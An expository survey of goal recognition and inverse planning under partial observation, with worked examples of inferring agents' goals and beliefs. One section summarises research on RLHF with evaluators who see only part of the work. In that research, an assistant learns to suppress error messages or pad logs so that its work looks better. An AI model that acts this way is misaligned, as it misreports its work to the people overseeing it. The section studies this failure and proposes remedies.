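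### Turning extra cost into a probability

An agent's real goal can fail this test if the agent wastes even one step. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, describes an agent that crosses a grid with six possible destinations and reaches one of them by a roundabout route. The original test would reject all six because the agent's path doesn't fit a shortest route to any of them. The paper's new version of the test ranks the goals instead.

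For each goal G and record O, the planner finds the cheapest plan that fits the record, with cost c(G, O), and the cheapest that doesn't, with cost c(G, ¬O). The difference is

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O).

The probability of the goal is then

P(G | O) = α · P(G) · 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ(G, O))),

where P(G) is how likely the goal was beforehand and α makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in softmax choice, a larger β means that the agent chooses cheaper plans more reliably. With β = 1 and both destinations equally likely at the start, Ben's walk gives these results:

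| Record | Carla's: cost with and without the record | Restaurant: cost with and without the record | Probability of Carla's | Probability of the restaurant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sighting | 4, 6 | 4, 4 | 64% | 36% |
| Both sightings | 6, 4 | 4, 4 | 19% | 81% |

Both goals passed the original test after the first sighting. The new formula ranks Carla's higher, because anyone taking the shortest route there must pass that corner, whereas someone going to the restaurant could have set off east.

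The formula uses only the optimal plan on each side and does not account for how many equally good plans there are. Six shortest routes lead to the restaurant, and two of them pass both corners. If Ben were equally likely to take any of the six, the chance of seeing him at both corners would be one in three, but the formula gives one in two. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation.

The formula also assumes the agent took the most efficient route during every gap in the record. If Ben went to Carla's while nobody was watching, dropped off some chairs and then walked towards the restaurant, the probability of the restaurant would still be 81%. The formula does not account for time, so even a suspiciously long gap would not change that probability.

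### Missing and false sightings

An observer with a camera on every corner should find it odd to have seen Ben only twice. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, therefore add a penalty for each sighting that a plan predicts but the record lacks. They also let the planner discard a recorded sighting as false, for a different penalty. The total for a plan π is

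V(π) = cost(π) + b₁ · M + b₂ · N,

where M is the number of missing sightings and N the number of false ones. In their experiments b₁ was 2 and b₂ was 4. They generate many plans, give those with lower totals a higher probability, and add up the probabilities of the plans that lead to the same goal.

Suppose the cameras record Ben one, two and three blocks north of his home, and then one block north of the restaurant. Was he going to Carla's, with the last camera mistaking somebody else for him, or did he turn off towards the restaurant? We can compare the cheapest plan of each kind:

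- **Carla's, with a false sighting:** four blocks, one missing sighting (at Carla's itself) and one false one, for a total of 4 + 2 + 4 = 10.
- **The restaurant, with every sighting correct:** six blocks and two missing sightings, for a total of 6 + 4 = 10.

With these weights the explanations tie. If b₂ were 3, the observer would treat the last sighting as a camera error and choose Carla's as the goal, whereas if b₂ were 5, the observer would treat it as evidence that Ben had turned off. In this example the observer assumes a camera error whenever b₂ is less than b₁ + 2, so the conclusion depends on how often the cameras miss people as well as how often they misidentify them. The 2010 formula cannot discard a sighting, and with β = 1 it gives the restaurant a probability of 87%.

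Sohrabi and colleagues compared their method with the 2010 method on more than a thousand problems from four simulated domains. They gave the observer 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the observations, and in half of the test conditions they added two random false ones. One version of their method used the thousand best plans it could find, and another used fifty plans that differed from one another. The table shows how often each method included the true goal among its candidates, meaning the goals it ranked highest or gave a probability above 5%.

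| Problems | 2010 method | Thousand cheapest plans | Fifty varied plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 59% | 60% | 83% |
| With false observations | 35% | 46% | 79% |

This measure is lenient and makes the version with varied plans look better than it is. In one domain, the task was to infer which of two activities a student was doing from their movements around a campus. With complete and accurate records, the varied plans ranked the true activity highest only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, while the 2010 method always did. The varied plans have a clearer advantage in a kitchen domain, where a false observation may not fit any plan. When the record contained false observations, the 2010 method ranked the true goal highest at most 14% of the time, compared with 43% to 86% for the varied plans.

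Sohrabi and colleagues also tried other penalties and found no significant difference. The choice of penalty therefore seems to matter little on their test problems, but this finding doesn't help an observer whose evidence is as evenly balanced as in Ben's case.

In their survey *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered (2021) warn that researchers use "noise" both for observations of things that never happened and for inefficient actions that did happen. A method that handles one may not handle the other. An observer can reasonably discard a false sighting of Ben, but if he really was on that corner, the observer still has to explain why.

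### When the agent takes a poor route

If an agent wanders, its behaviour should be weaker evidence of where it is going. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, prove that the 2010 formula instead assigns the leading goal a higher probability when the agent's behaviour becomes more wasteful by the same amount for every goal.

The cause is the 1 in the denominator, 1 + e^(βΔ). It reduces every goal's score, but the best goal's most, because that goal has the smallest e^(βΔ). When all the cost differences grow, the 1 matters less and the best goal's probability rises. Suppose that after the two original sightings, Ben walks once round a block in full view and returns to the same corner. This adds four to the cost of fitting the record for each destination. The loop is no evidence of which destination he prefers, but it raises the probability of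 the restaurant from 80.7% to 87.9%.

Masters and Sardina drop the 1 and let the observed behaviour determine β. Their rationality measure is

RM = max over goals G of c(G) / c(G, O),

where c(G) is the cost of the best plan for G with no record to fit. The measure is 1 if the agent's behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and falls as the behaviour becomes wasteful for all of them. Each goal's probability is then proportional to e^(−βΔ), with β = RM^γ. The constant γ controls how quickly confidence drops, and the table uses γ = 2.

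| What Ben does | Restaurant, 2010 formula | Restaurant, Masters and Sardina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes both corners | 80.7% | 88.1% |
| Walks once round the block | 87.9% | 62.2% |
| Walks round it again | 88.1% | 55.5% |

The correction changes how confident the observer should be, but never the ranking of the goals. This also helps with agents that zigzag. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, the 2010 formula gives one goal a probability of 98% and, a few steps later, gives another more than 99%. With their formula, the probabilities of the most and least likely of the three goals differ by only seven percentage points by the end of the path.

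They also point out a bias in the penalties for missing sightings. The method of Sohrabi and colleagues counts every unrecorded step of a plan, including future steps, and the best route to a distant goal has more future steps. If an agent wanders aimlessly, the method therefore increasingly favours nearby goals.

A low rationality measure doesn't show what is wrong. Ben might be drunk, trying to mislead the neighbours, unable to see a closed road ahead or poor at planning routes. Or he might be walking efficiently to a friend's house that isn't on the observer's list. Gaps in the observations cause the opposite error. The measure is calculated as if the agent took the most efficient route between sightings, so removing sightings can only make an agent look more rational. If nobody had seen Ben circling the block, his score would have stayed at 1.

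### Inefficient movements that people recognise quickly

People don't always find efficient behaviour the clearest sign of a goal, although all these formulas treat it that way. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) analyses an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush in which thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects and guessed which one as quickly as they could. Each person saw fourteen paths, from straight lines to wide curves. The paper reports that, for each object, people tended to respond fastest to the path that stayed farthest from the other object. This was the straight path for one object, but the most roundabout path in the experiment for the other.

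One possible reason is that an exaggerated movement rules out the alternative. Robotics researchers distinguish predictable motion, which people expect if they already know the goal, from legible motion, which helps them discover it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) gives an example in which the most legible path curves away from the other possible goals. But in the robot-arm experiment, a standard legibility score explained only about 5% of the variation in response times, while the formulas of Ramírez and Geffner and of Masters and Sardina explained 39%.

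The 2022 study proposes that people compare what they see with movements they already know, and assume efficiency only when nothing similar comes to mind. An algorithm that did this explained 69% of the variation. The researchers had given the algorithm all fourteen paths, whereas participants discovered them one at a time, but it performed no worse when the path being observed was left out. The idea seems plausible, though the evidence comes from one task with two goals.

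*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) also replaces the assumption of efficiency with knowledge of how the agent usually behaves. In its example, a woman can reach the grocery by walking north and then east, or east and then north. The routes are equally long, but she always goes north first because that takes her through a park. Her workplace is to the south-east. If she sets off east, an observer who assumes only efficiency has no reason to prefer either destination. An observer who knows she always goes through the park would guess that she is going to work.

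GRAIL collects examples of the agent pursuing each goal, trains a separate model to imitate each set, and then checks which model best predicts the actions in a new, unfinished path. Elhadad and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid using the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error and is 1 for a perfect result. When the agent had a habit like the woman's and the observer saw the first 20% to 40% of its path, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1. An older method, which had learned efficient behaviour by trial and error, scored between 0.3 and 0.5. When the agent behaved optimally and there were only two or four goals, the older method usually did slightly better than GRAIL.

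These results still depend on assumptions about the agent. Training GRAIL requires examples in which the agent's goal is already known. The agent must also keep the same habits, and its current goal must be on the list of candidate goals. If the woman has avoided the park since it flooded, knowing her old habit makes the observer's guess worse.

### Learning what an agent values from a partly hidden path

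An observer with no list of possible goals can use inverse reinforcement learning to learn what the agent cares about more generally. This method infers a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how good or bad it is for the agent. *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (Bogert, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in which a simulated drone watches a fugitive cross a grid partly covered by forest. The drone has a correct model of how the fugitive can move, but has to learn what he is trying to reach or avoid.

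The reward is a weighted sum of features, Σₖ θₖφₖ(s, a). Each feature φₖ is 1 or 0 depending on the situation s and the action a, and its weight θₖ is how much the agent likes or dislikes it. The fugitive's reward has three features: making a move, reaching the safe sector, and entering a dangerous sector.

Many sets of weights could explain the same behaviour. The maximum entropy method spreads probability as evenly as it can over all possible paths, while ensuring that each feature occurs as often, on average, as in the record. The result is a softmax choice over whole paths, in which the probability of a path X is proportional to e^(Σₖ θₖFₖ(X)), where θₖ is the weight of feature k and Fₖ(X) counts how often that feature occurs along the path.

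The forest makes these counts incomplete. If the observer simply ignores the hidden parts, it learns nothing about features that occur only there. Bogert and colleagues instead estimate the hidden parts and the weights in turn, using a general technique called expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with random weights.
2. For each visible part Y of a path, use the current weights to work out how likely each possible hidden part Z is.
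3. Average the feature counts over these possibilities. This is the expectation step.
4. Find new weights that reproduce the averaged counts. This is the maximisation step.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

Suppose the fugitive often has to choose between two equally long tracks, one of which crosses a stream. Half of these choices are in a clearing, where the drone can see him, and he crosses the stream in 80% of them. The other half are hidden by forest. If the stream's weight starts at zero, the method estimates that he crosses it in 50% of the hidden cases, which gives an average of 65% across all cases. It then adjusts the weight to match that average, so its estimate for the hidden cases rises to 65% in the next round. The overall figure becomes 72.5%, then about 76%, and gradually approaches 80%.

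The method estimates the weight the fugitive gives to streams from his movements in the clearing, then applies it to the forest. This is reasonable if he feels the same about streams in both places, but not if he crosses them under cover to hide his tracks.

If he made this choice only in the forest, the record would contain no information about it. A starting weight that implied a 73% chance of crossing would never change, so the final estimate would also be 73%. Bogert and colleagues run the method from several starting points and keep the result with the highest entropy, which here means the one closest to an even split. As with Booth and Nittka's rational explanation, the observer assumes as little as possible but may still be wrong.

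An aspect of an action can also be hidden. In another test, people sorted 24 balls into two bins and had to grip the soft clay ones gently. Cameras recorded their movements but not the force of their grip. But a gentle grip usually takes longer, so the timing partly indicated the force. A robot arm that learned from these recordings sorted the balls correctly and handled the soft ones gently.

### Later methods for hidden paths

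Expectation-maximisation can be slow, and it may settle on weights that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, search directly for the reward function R that maximises

Pr(R) · ∏_Y Σ_Z Pr(Y, Z | R).

Here Pr(R) is how plausible the reward function was beforehand. The sum covers everything that could have happened in the gaps, and the product combines all the recorded paths. The formula counts every route through a gap, unlike the 2010 formula for recognising goals, which counts only the optimal one. To keep the sum manageable, the program searches forwards from the last sighting before a gap and backwards from the first one after it, and keeps only the possibilities that both searches reach.

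Suresh and Doshi also include the probability that the observer's sensors misreport what the agent did. This probability serves the same purpose as Sohrabi and colleagues' penalty for false sightings, but an observer can estimate it by testing the sensors. Suresh and Doshi's method was faster and more accurate than expectation-maximisation in tests on a simulated fugitive and a robot that learned to sort onions.

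Other papers have extended the original method. *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* (Bogert and Doshi, 2017) adapts it to robots that block one another from view, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) also accounts for unreliable sightings. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) builds uncertainty about the observations into the maximum entropy principle. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2022) reports a method that performed better than several others and worse only than inference with perfect knowledge of the agent's path.

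Suresh and Doshi assume that the observer knows which moments are missing. This is realistic when a worker steps in front of a camera, because the observer can see that the view is blocked. It is less realistic when the agent's reasons change unobserved. For example, a drone could follow the fugitive's every step and still miss a radio message telling him that the safe sector had moved.

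## Agents that see only part of their world

If an agent, like the fugitive, sees only part of its surroundings, the observer has to infer what it has seen and what it believes, as well as what it wants.

### How an agent acts on a partial view

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model lists the situations the world can be in, the available actions and their likely effects, what the agent is likely to see in each situation, and how good or bad each result is for the agent. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

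The agent doesn't know which situation it is in, so it assigns a probability to each possible one. These probabilities are its belief, and it updates them whenever it sees something. It then chooses the actions that will bring it the most reward on average, given its belief.

Suppose Marta is at a junction on her way to the station, which is four blocks away by the footbridge and six by the road. The bridge is two blocks from the junction. If she finds it closed, she will have to come back and take the road, walking ten blocks in all. If she thinks the bridge is open with probability p, she can expect to walk 4p + 10(1 − p) blocks on average by trying it. This is less than six only if p is more than two-thirds.

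At first Marta thinks the chance is 50%, so the road is better. Then somebody walks towards her from the direction of the bridge. She expects this to happen 60% of the time when the bridge is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is open is now

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%,

so she tries the bridge. An observer who didn't notice the passer-by would have trouble explaining why.

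### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Inverse planning works backwards from the action. The observer considers many combinations of beliefs and goals and asks how likely each would have made the agent to act as it did. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give this formula for a single action:

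Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) · Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) · Pr(P | S) · Pr(B₀, D, S).

The left side is the probability of the agent's beliefs (B) and desires (D), what it saw (P) and the situation (S), given its action (A). The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, the last factor is the prior probability of the initial belief B₀, the desires and the situation. The other factors are the chance that the agent would see P in that situation, the chance that seeing P would change its belief from B₀ to B₁, and the chance that it would then choose A, which is a softmax choice. For a longer record, the observer repeats the calculation at each step.

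Suppose the observer knows that the footbridge is closed and sees Marta turn towards it. She may be going to the station and think the bridge is open, or she may be going to a café at the near end of the bridge. Beforehand, the observer gives the station a probability of 80% and the café 20%. The observer also thinks it equally likely that Marta is sure the bridge is open and that she knows it is closed. With β = 1, the calculation is:

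| Goal | Marta thinks the bridge is | Probability beforehand | Chance of turning towards the bridge | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Station | open | 40% | 88% | 63% |
| Station | closed | 40% | 2% | 1% |
| Café | open | 10% | 98% | 18% |
| Café | closed | 10% | 98% | 18% |

The chances in the fourth column depend on how many blocks she would walk after each choice. If she wants the station and thinks the bridge is open, turning towards it saves two blocks, so the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If she wants the station but knows the bridge is closed, turning towards it adds four blocks. If she wants the café, turning towards the bridge saves four blocks, because she would otherwise walk two blocks along the road and two back.

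The station is still nearly twice as likely as the café. But an observer who assumes that Marta knows everything about the town uses only the rows in which she knows the bridge is closed, and gives the café a probability of 93%. So whether the walk suggests a false belief or a different goal depends on whether anybody told her about the closure. If she passes the café, reaches the barrier and turns round, we can rule out the café, and the probability that she thought the bridge was open rises to 98%.

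### How people explain a detour

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking space. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this thought that he liked Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck never appeared, and that he had probably expected to find it behind the building.

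In the first experiment, 16 people watched such animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the hidden space. Baker and colleagues analyzed 73 scenarios and excluded five others in which no rational agent would have behaved as shown.

In the second experiment, 176 people had to work out the positions of three food carts they couldn't see. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, that A and B might be closed, and that he would keep looking until he found the best open cart. On one path, he looked at the north position, went on until he could see the west one, and then returned north to eat. People concluded that B was in the north and A in the west. If C had been in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east, so A must have been in the west and closed.

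Baker and colleagues compared their full model with three simpler ones. The first assumed that the agent knew where everything was, and the second assumed that he didn't mind how far he walked. The third left out beliefs and goals and predicted people's judgements directly from features of the agent's movement, such as whether he was heading towards a truck. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

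| Model | Desires, first experiment | Beliefs, first experiment | Cart positions, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement model predicted belief ratings almost as well as the full model, but it had ten weights fitted to people's ratings, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. In the second experiment it did much worse, even with 48 weights.

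The figure of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the 73 scenarios were variations on seven basic types, and within a type the full model hardly predicted the differences in people's ratings of desires. It did somewhat better with beliefs. More importantly, the experiments are good evidence that people explain behaviour by inverse planning, but they can't show that the explanations are true, because the agents were shapes on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that, outside simple tasks such as walking to lunch, people may expect too much rationality from others.

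People also use this kind of reasoning to decide whom to watch, and for how long. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), people played a treasure hunt in which they could explore for themselves or, at a smaller cost, watch a player who already knew where the useful objects were. A model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed what watching would reveal against its cost made predictions that had a correlation of 0.83 with how long people watched. Models without either of these abilities did worse.

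### Agents with a mistaken model of their task

The student didn't know where the trucks were, but he understood how everything else worked. An agent can also be wrong about the rules of its world, such as how often food appears in a certain place. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) assumes that the agent does what would be best if its beliefs were correct. The observer then tries to infer those beliefs, along with the agent's rewards and costs.

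Their test uses a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and each box shows a colour that hints at whether it contains any. The animal can move between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. It understands the task but has the wrong numbers:

| Chance at each step | True value | What the animal assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food appears in box 1 | 15% | 20% |
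| Food disappears from box 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Food appears in box 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 4% | 8% |

After the animal empties box 1, it expects new food to take five steps on average, but the real average is nearly seven. It may therefore come back too early. An observer who assumed the animal knew the true rates might conclude that it didn't mind wasted trips, even though each move reduces its reward by 0.2 and each button press by 0.3, while the food adds 1.

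The observer knows every colour the animal saw and every action it took, but not its beliefs. Wu and colleagues handle the missing beliefs with expectation-maximisation, which Bogert and colleagues used for the hidden parts of a path. For each guess about the animal's assumptions and costs, the observer works out the best way to behave and can then estimate the animal's beliefs at each moment from what it saw and did.

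Wu and colleagues report that the method recovered the simulated animal's assumptions and rewards, but they had given the observer the correct structure of the task. The model allows only fixed rates, so the method would use them even to describe a real animal that thought food was more likely to appear in a box it had left alone for a long time.

Solving the planning problem again for every guess is slow, especially when an agent can move continuously instead of choosing among a few actions. For such tasks, Kwon and colleagues' *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) trains a single neural network to produce good behavior under any combination of assumptions and costs. The observer can then search for the combination that fits the record without planning again each time.

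### If the observer can't see what the agent sees

Wu's observer knows which colours the boxes showed. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls the cues, but an animal may still see them poorly. The experimenter also cannot observe the commands its brain sends to its muscles. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) therefore use only measurements of what happened, such as the path of a hand. They do not assume they know what the agent saw, what it believed or which commands it gave.

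The difficulty is that the agent's next movement depends on its belief, which depends on everything it has seen so far. The observer deals with this by keeping track of a range of possible beliefs:

1. Start with a distribution over what the agent might believe.
2. For given values of the agent's costs and the noise in its senses and muscles, predict its next position together with its next belief.
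3. Compare the predicted position with the recorded one. This shows how well the values fit.
4. Use the recorded position to narrow down what the agent probably believes now, and go on to the next moment.

The observer repeats this for the whole record and adjusts the values until the recorded movements are as likely as possible. To keep the calculation manageable, the method treats the uncertainty at each step as a bell curve and approximates curved relationships with straight lines. Straub and colleagues tested it on two standard control problems (balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum) and on models of human walking and reaching.

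Straub and colleagues also tested whether their method could distinguish an agent that sees poorly from one that doesn't much mind extra movement. Suppose someone leaves her path at night to stand under a street lamp before walking on. She may see badly and need the light, or she may see fairly well and not mind the extra steps. The method separated the two influences in a task where the agent could see better in some places than in others. This works only because the observer has a detailed model of how the agent sees, moves and updates its beliefs, with just a few values left to fill in. If the record of the path is incomplete, the observer has to use a slower version of the calculation.

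### Several models can be equally rational

An observer may not have such a detailed model. Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents*, assume only that the agent acts rationally for some goal, and look for every combination of beliefs, goal and available actions that would make its behaviour rational. They measure the rationality of a plan by

R = e^(L* − L),

where L is the length of the plan and L* is the length of the shortest plan for the same goal, given the same beliefs. R is 1 if the plan is optimal and falls towards 0 as it becomes more wasteful.

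By this measure, three of the four explanations in the table for Marta's turn towards the bridge have a rationality of 1. In the fourth, she is going to the station and knows the bridge is closed, so her best plan takes ten blocks instead of six and R is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. We can't tell from this which of the other three is right, but we can conclude that she thinks the bridge is open or is going to the café, since at least one of these is true in each. This resembles one of Nittka and Booth's safe conclusions, except that it depends on the list of goals being complete.

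There are usually far too many combinations to check one by one, so Persiani and Hellström's algorithm tries random ones, stores those that make the behaviour look rational, and increasingly tries combinations that resemble them. In their example, a building-management program detects somebody walking towards a locked door without first fetching the key, and infers that this person thinks the door is open.

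This approach has the problem that Dennett illustrated with the lectern, because we are free to choose beliefs that fit the behavior. If Marta walked into a field, we could suppose that she thought the station was there. A method that also accounts for how likely each belief was beforehand, as Baker and colleagues' does, would rate this explanation as poor.

### Inverse planning with language models

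Baker and colleagues had to list all the possible beliefs and desires by hand, which is practical for three food trucks but not for ordinary life. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to suggest possible preferences and estimate how likely the agent's actions would be under each. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each preference.

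They tested this on a version of the food-truck task from *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011). The agent walks past an open Chinese restaurant and a Mexican one until it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to the Chinese one. The best explanation is that it likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Given twenty possible explanations, the combined method assigned this one a probability of 48.4%. The same language model, GPT-4o, gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when asked to reason step by step. Two other ways of prompting the model to reason and reflect made it more confident that the agent simply preferred Chinese food, which it ended up eating. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent still turned back, the combined method lowered the probability of the original explanation to 0.3%. GPT-4o is an old model,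 so the comparison is better evidence for the value of the explicit calculation than for the limits of language models.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, also use a language model to estimate how likely an action is, given a goal and a belief. They train a small model on simulated household activities and use the resulting change in its estimates to correct those of a much larger model with broader knowledge of the world. On a test with 600 questions about people looking for things in a simulated flat, the method answered 81.3% correctly, compared with 93.0% for people.

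These methods make it easier to consider many explanations, but they can only weigh the ones the language model generates. If those leave out the possibility that Marta doesn't know about the closure, Bayes' rule can't give it any weight.

An alternative is to learn the connection between behaviour and beliefs from examples. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, train neural networks on simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places, some of which they wrongly think are closed. One part of the system estimates what a pedestrian likes, and another estimates what they believe is open. If somebody often used to go to a café but has stopped, the system can treat this as evidence that they think it has closed. It can do so because the simulated pedestrians' tastes never change, whereas a real person may just be tired of the café.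 Doering and colleagues acknowledge that many mental states fit any finite record of behaviour, and don't claim that behaviour alone could identify the right one. Their system learns from examples in which the simulator supplies the true beliefs and desires.

### Learning preferences from judgements made on a partial view

Developers of AI systems often have to infer what people want from their judgements instead of their actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. From many such choices, a learning program infers how much the person values each outcome, then trains an AI assistant to produce outcomes it infers the person values highly. Here the person is the agent, and the learning program is the observer.

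The usual method assumes that the person saw everything the assistant did and made a softmax choice. If so, enough comparisons determine the value of every possible course of events, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which one is best.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens if the person sees only part of the assistant's work, such as a log file. Let G(s) be the real value to the person of a course of events s, and B(s | o) the probability that the person gives to s after seeing o. The person then judges what they saw by its average value,

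V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s),

and prefers o to o′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))). A learner that ignores the partial view will mistake V for G, and so will train the assistant to do what looks good to the person.

Suppose the assistant has to install a program, and a visible error is worth −5 to the person. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. If the log shows no errors, the person doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried the installation, which would be worth 0. If they give a hidden failure a probability of 20%, a log without errors is worth −1.2 to them on average. They will usually prefer it to a log with an error, so the assistant will learn to hide its errors. With these numbers, it would stop only if the person thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

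Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the person tends to assume that no message means the assistant didn't install anything, the assistant will learn to produce a long log that the person doesn't want to read, to prove that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways for the training to go wrong, in a certain sense. They assume that the same events always produce the same view, and that there are unlimited comparisons. They then compare an assistant that is best by the learned values, but not in reality, with one that is best in reality but not by the learned values. Relative to the second, the first must do at least one of two things:

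- **Deceptive inflation:** it looks better to the person, and the person overestimates its work by more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the person underestimates its work by less on average, but the work is actually worse.

The proof holds even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive. Training favours whatever the person judges to be good, and they judge some behaviour to be good only because of what they can't see.

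### What modelling the person's beliefs repairs

If the learner knows B, it can look for values G that explain the person's choices given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines G up to a constant and an ambiguity, the set of changes to G that leave V the same for everything the person might see. Sometimes no such change exists, as in the example with the long log, and the learner can recover the right values.

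It is not true in the example with suppressed errors. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. Suppose the person thinks the two cases are equally likely and values such a log at 5. Success may be worth 5 in both cases, or it may be worth 0 with error messages on and 10 with them off. Comparing logs cannot distinguish these possibilities, and a learner that settled on the second would still train the assistant to suppress error messages.

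Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner with a simulated person in four versions of these tasks. The learner that treated the person as seeing everything never found the best behaviour, while the one given the person's beliefs found it in three versions. The researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

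Identifying a person's beliefs is harder, since nobody assigns a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person thinks in terms of a limited number of features and values each separately. They mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand were holding it. If the learner knows that the viewers believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can count their approval as approval of grasping.

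Suppose a person gives a score of 3 to a video in which they think the hand grasped the ball, and 1 to a video in which they think it grasped the ball and knocked over a cup. The learner can infer that grasping is worth 3 and knocking over the cup −2. It can then correctly give 0 to a video in which the hand only hovers in front of the ball. But if the person had always believed that both events happened together, the learner could infer only that their values add up to 1.

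In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person believed they saw. The person's beliefs can be false, as long as the learner knows them and they vary enough.

The learner doesn't need an exact list of the person's features either. Lang and Forré prove that another model will do if it can reproduce every set of values and judgements that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, which might work if weighted sums of those features correspond to what the person has in mind, but they haven't tested this. Adding features makes the first condition easier to meet, because the model is more likely to include everything the person cares about. It also makes the second harder to meet, because the learner needs more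 varied judgements to work out what each feature is worth.

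## Agents with limited planning and memory

Marta might have learned that the footbridge was closed but turned towards it anyway because she forgot or didn't think ahead. The calculation of her goal allowed for this only as a random error with a 2% chance. Softmax choice treats every kind of mistake as random, and β sets how common mistakes are.

### What β measures

Utility is a number for how good an option is for the agent. Under softmax choice, the agent picks option i with probability

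P(i) = e^(βUᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βUⱼ),

where Uᵢ is the utility of option i and the sum covers all the options. With only two options, A and B, this becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B))).

If β is 0, the agent picks at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the better option.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes several justifications for this formula. One is the maximum entropy argument, which Bogert and colleagues used for the fugitive's paths. Another is that finding the best option takes energy, so an agent with little to spare will often choose a worse one. On the second view, β describes a limit of the agent, but an observer can only estimate it from the record.

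### How a missed message looks like carelessness

Yusuf's office has two coffee machines, and coffee from machine A is worth one unit more to him than coffee from machine B. An observer who notes his choice every morning finds that he uses A 70% of the time. Setting P(A) to 0.7 gives

β = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85,

so Yusuf seems rather careless. In fact he never makes a mistake. On 30% of mornings a colleague tells him that A is broken, and the observer doesn't hear it.

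Recording more mornings won't reveal the error, because a β of 0.85 fits the data perfectly, but other kinds of observations would. The table assumes that a broken machine stays broken all day.

| What the observer records | Softmax choice with β = 0.85 | What Yusuf does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More mornings like the first ones | A 70% | A 70% |
| A's coffee improves, so the difference is 3 | A 93% | A 70% |
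| B's coffee improves, so the difference is 0.1 | A 52% | A 70% |
| The office gets a machine C, one unit worse than B | A 62%, B 27%, C 11% | A 70%, B 30%, never C |
| Yusuf has a second coffee later in the day | same machine 58% | always the same machine |
| Yusuf arrives before anyone can tell him anything | A 70% | always A |

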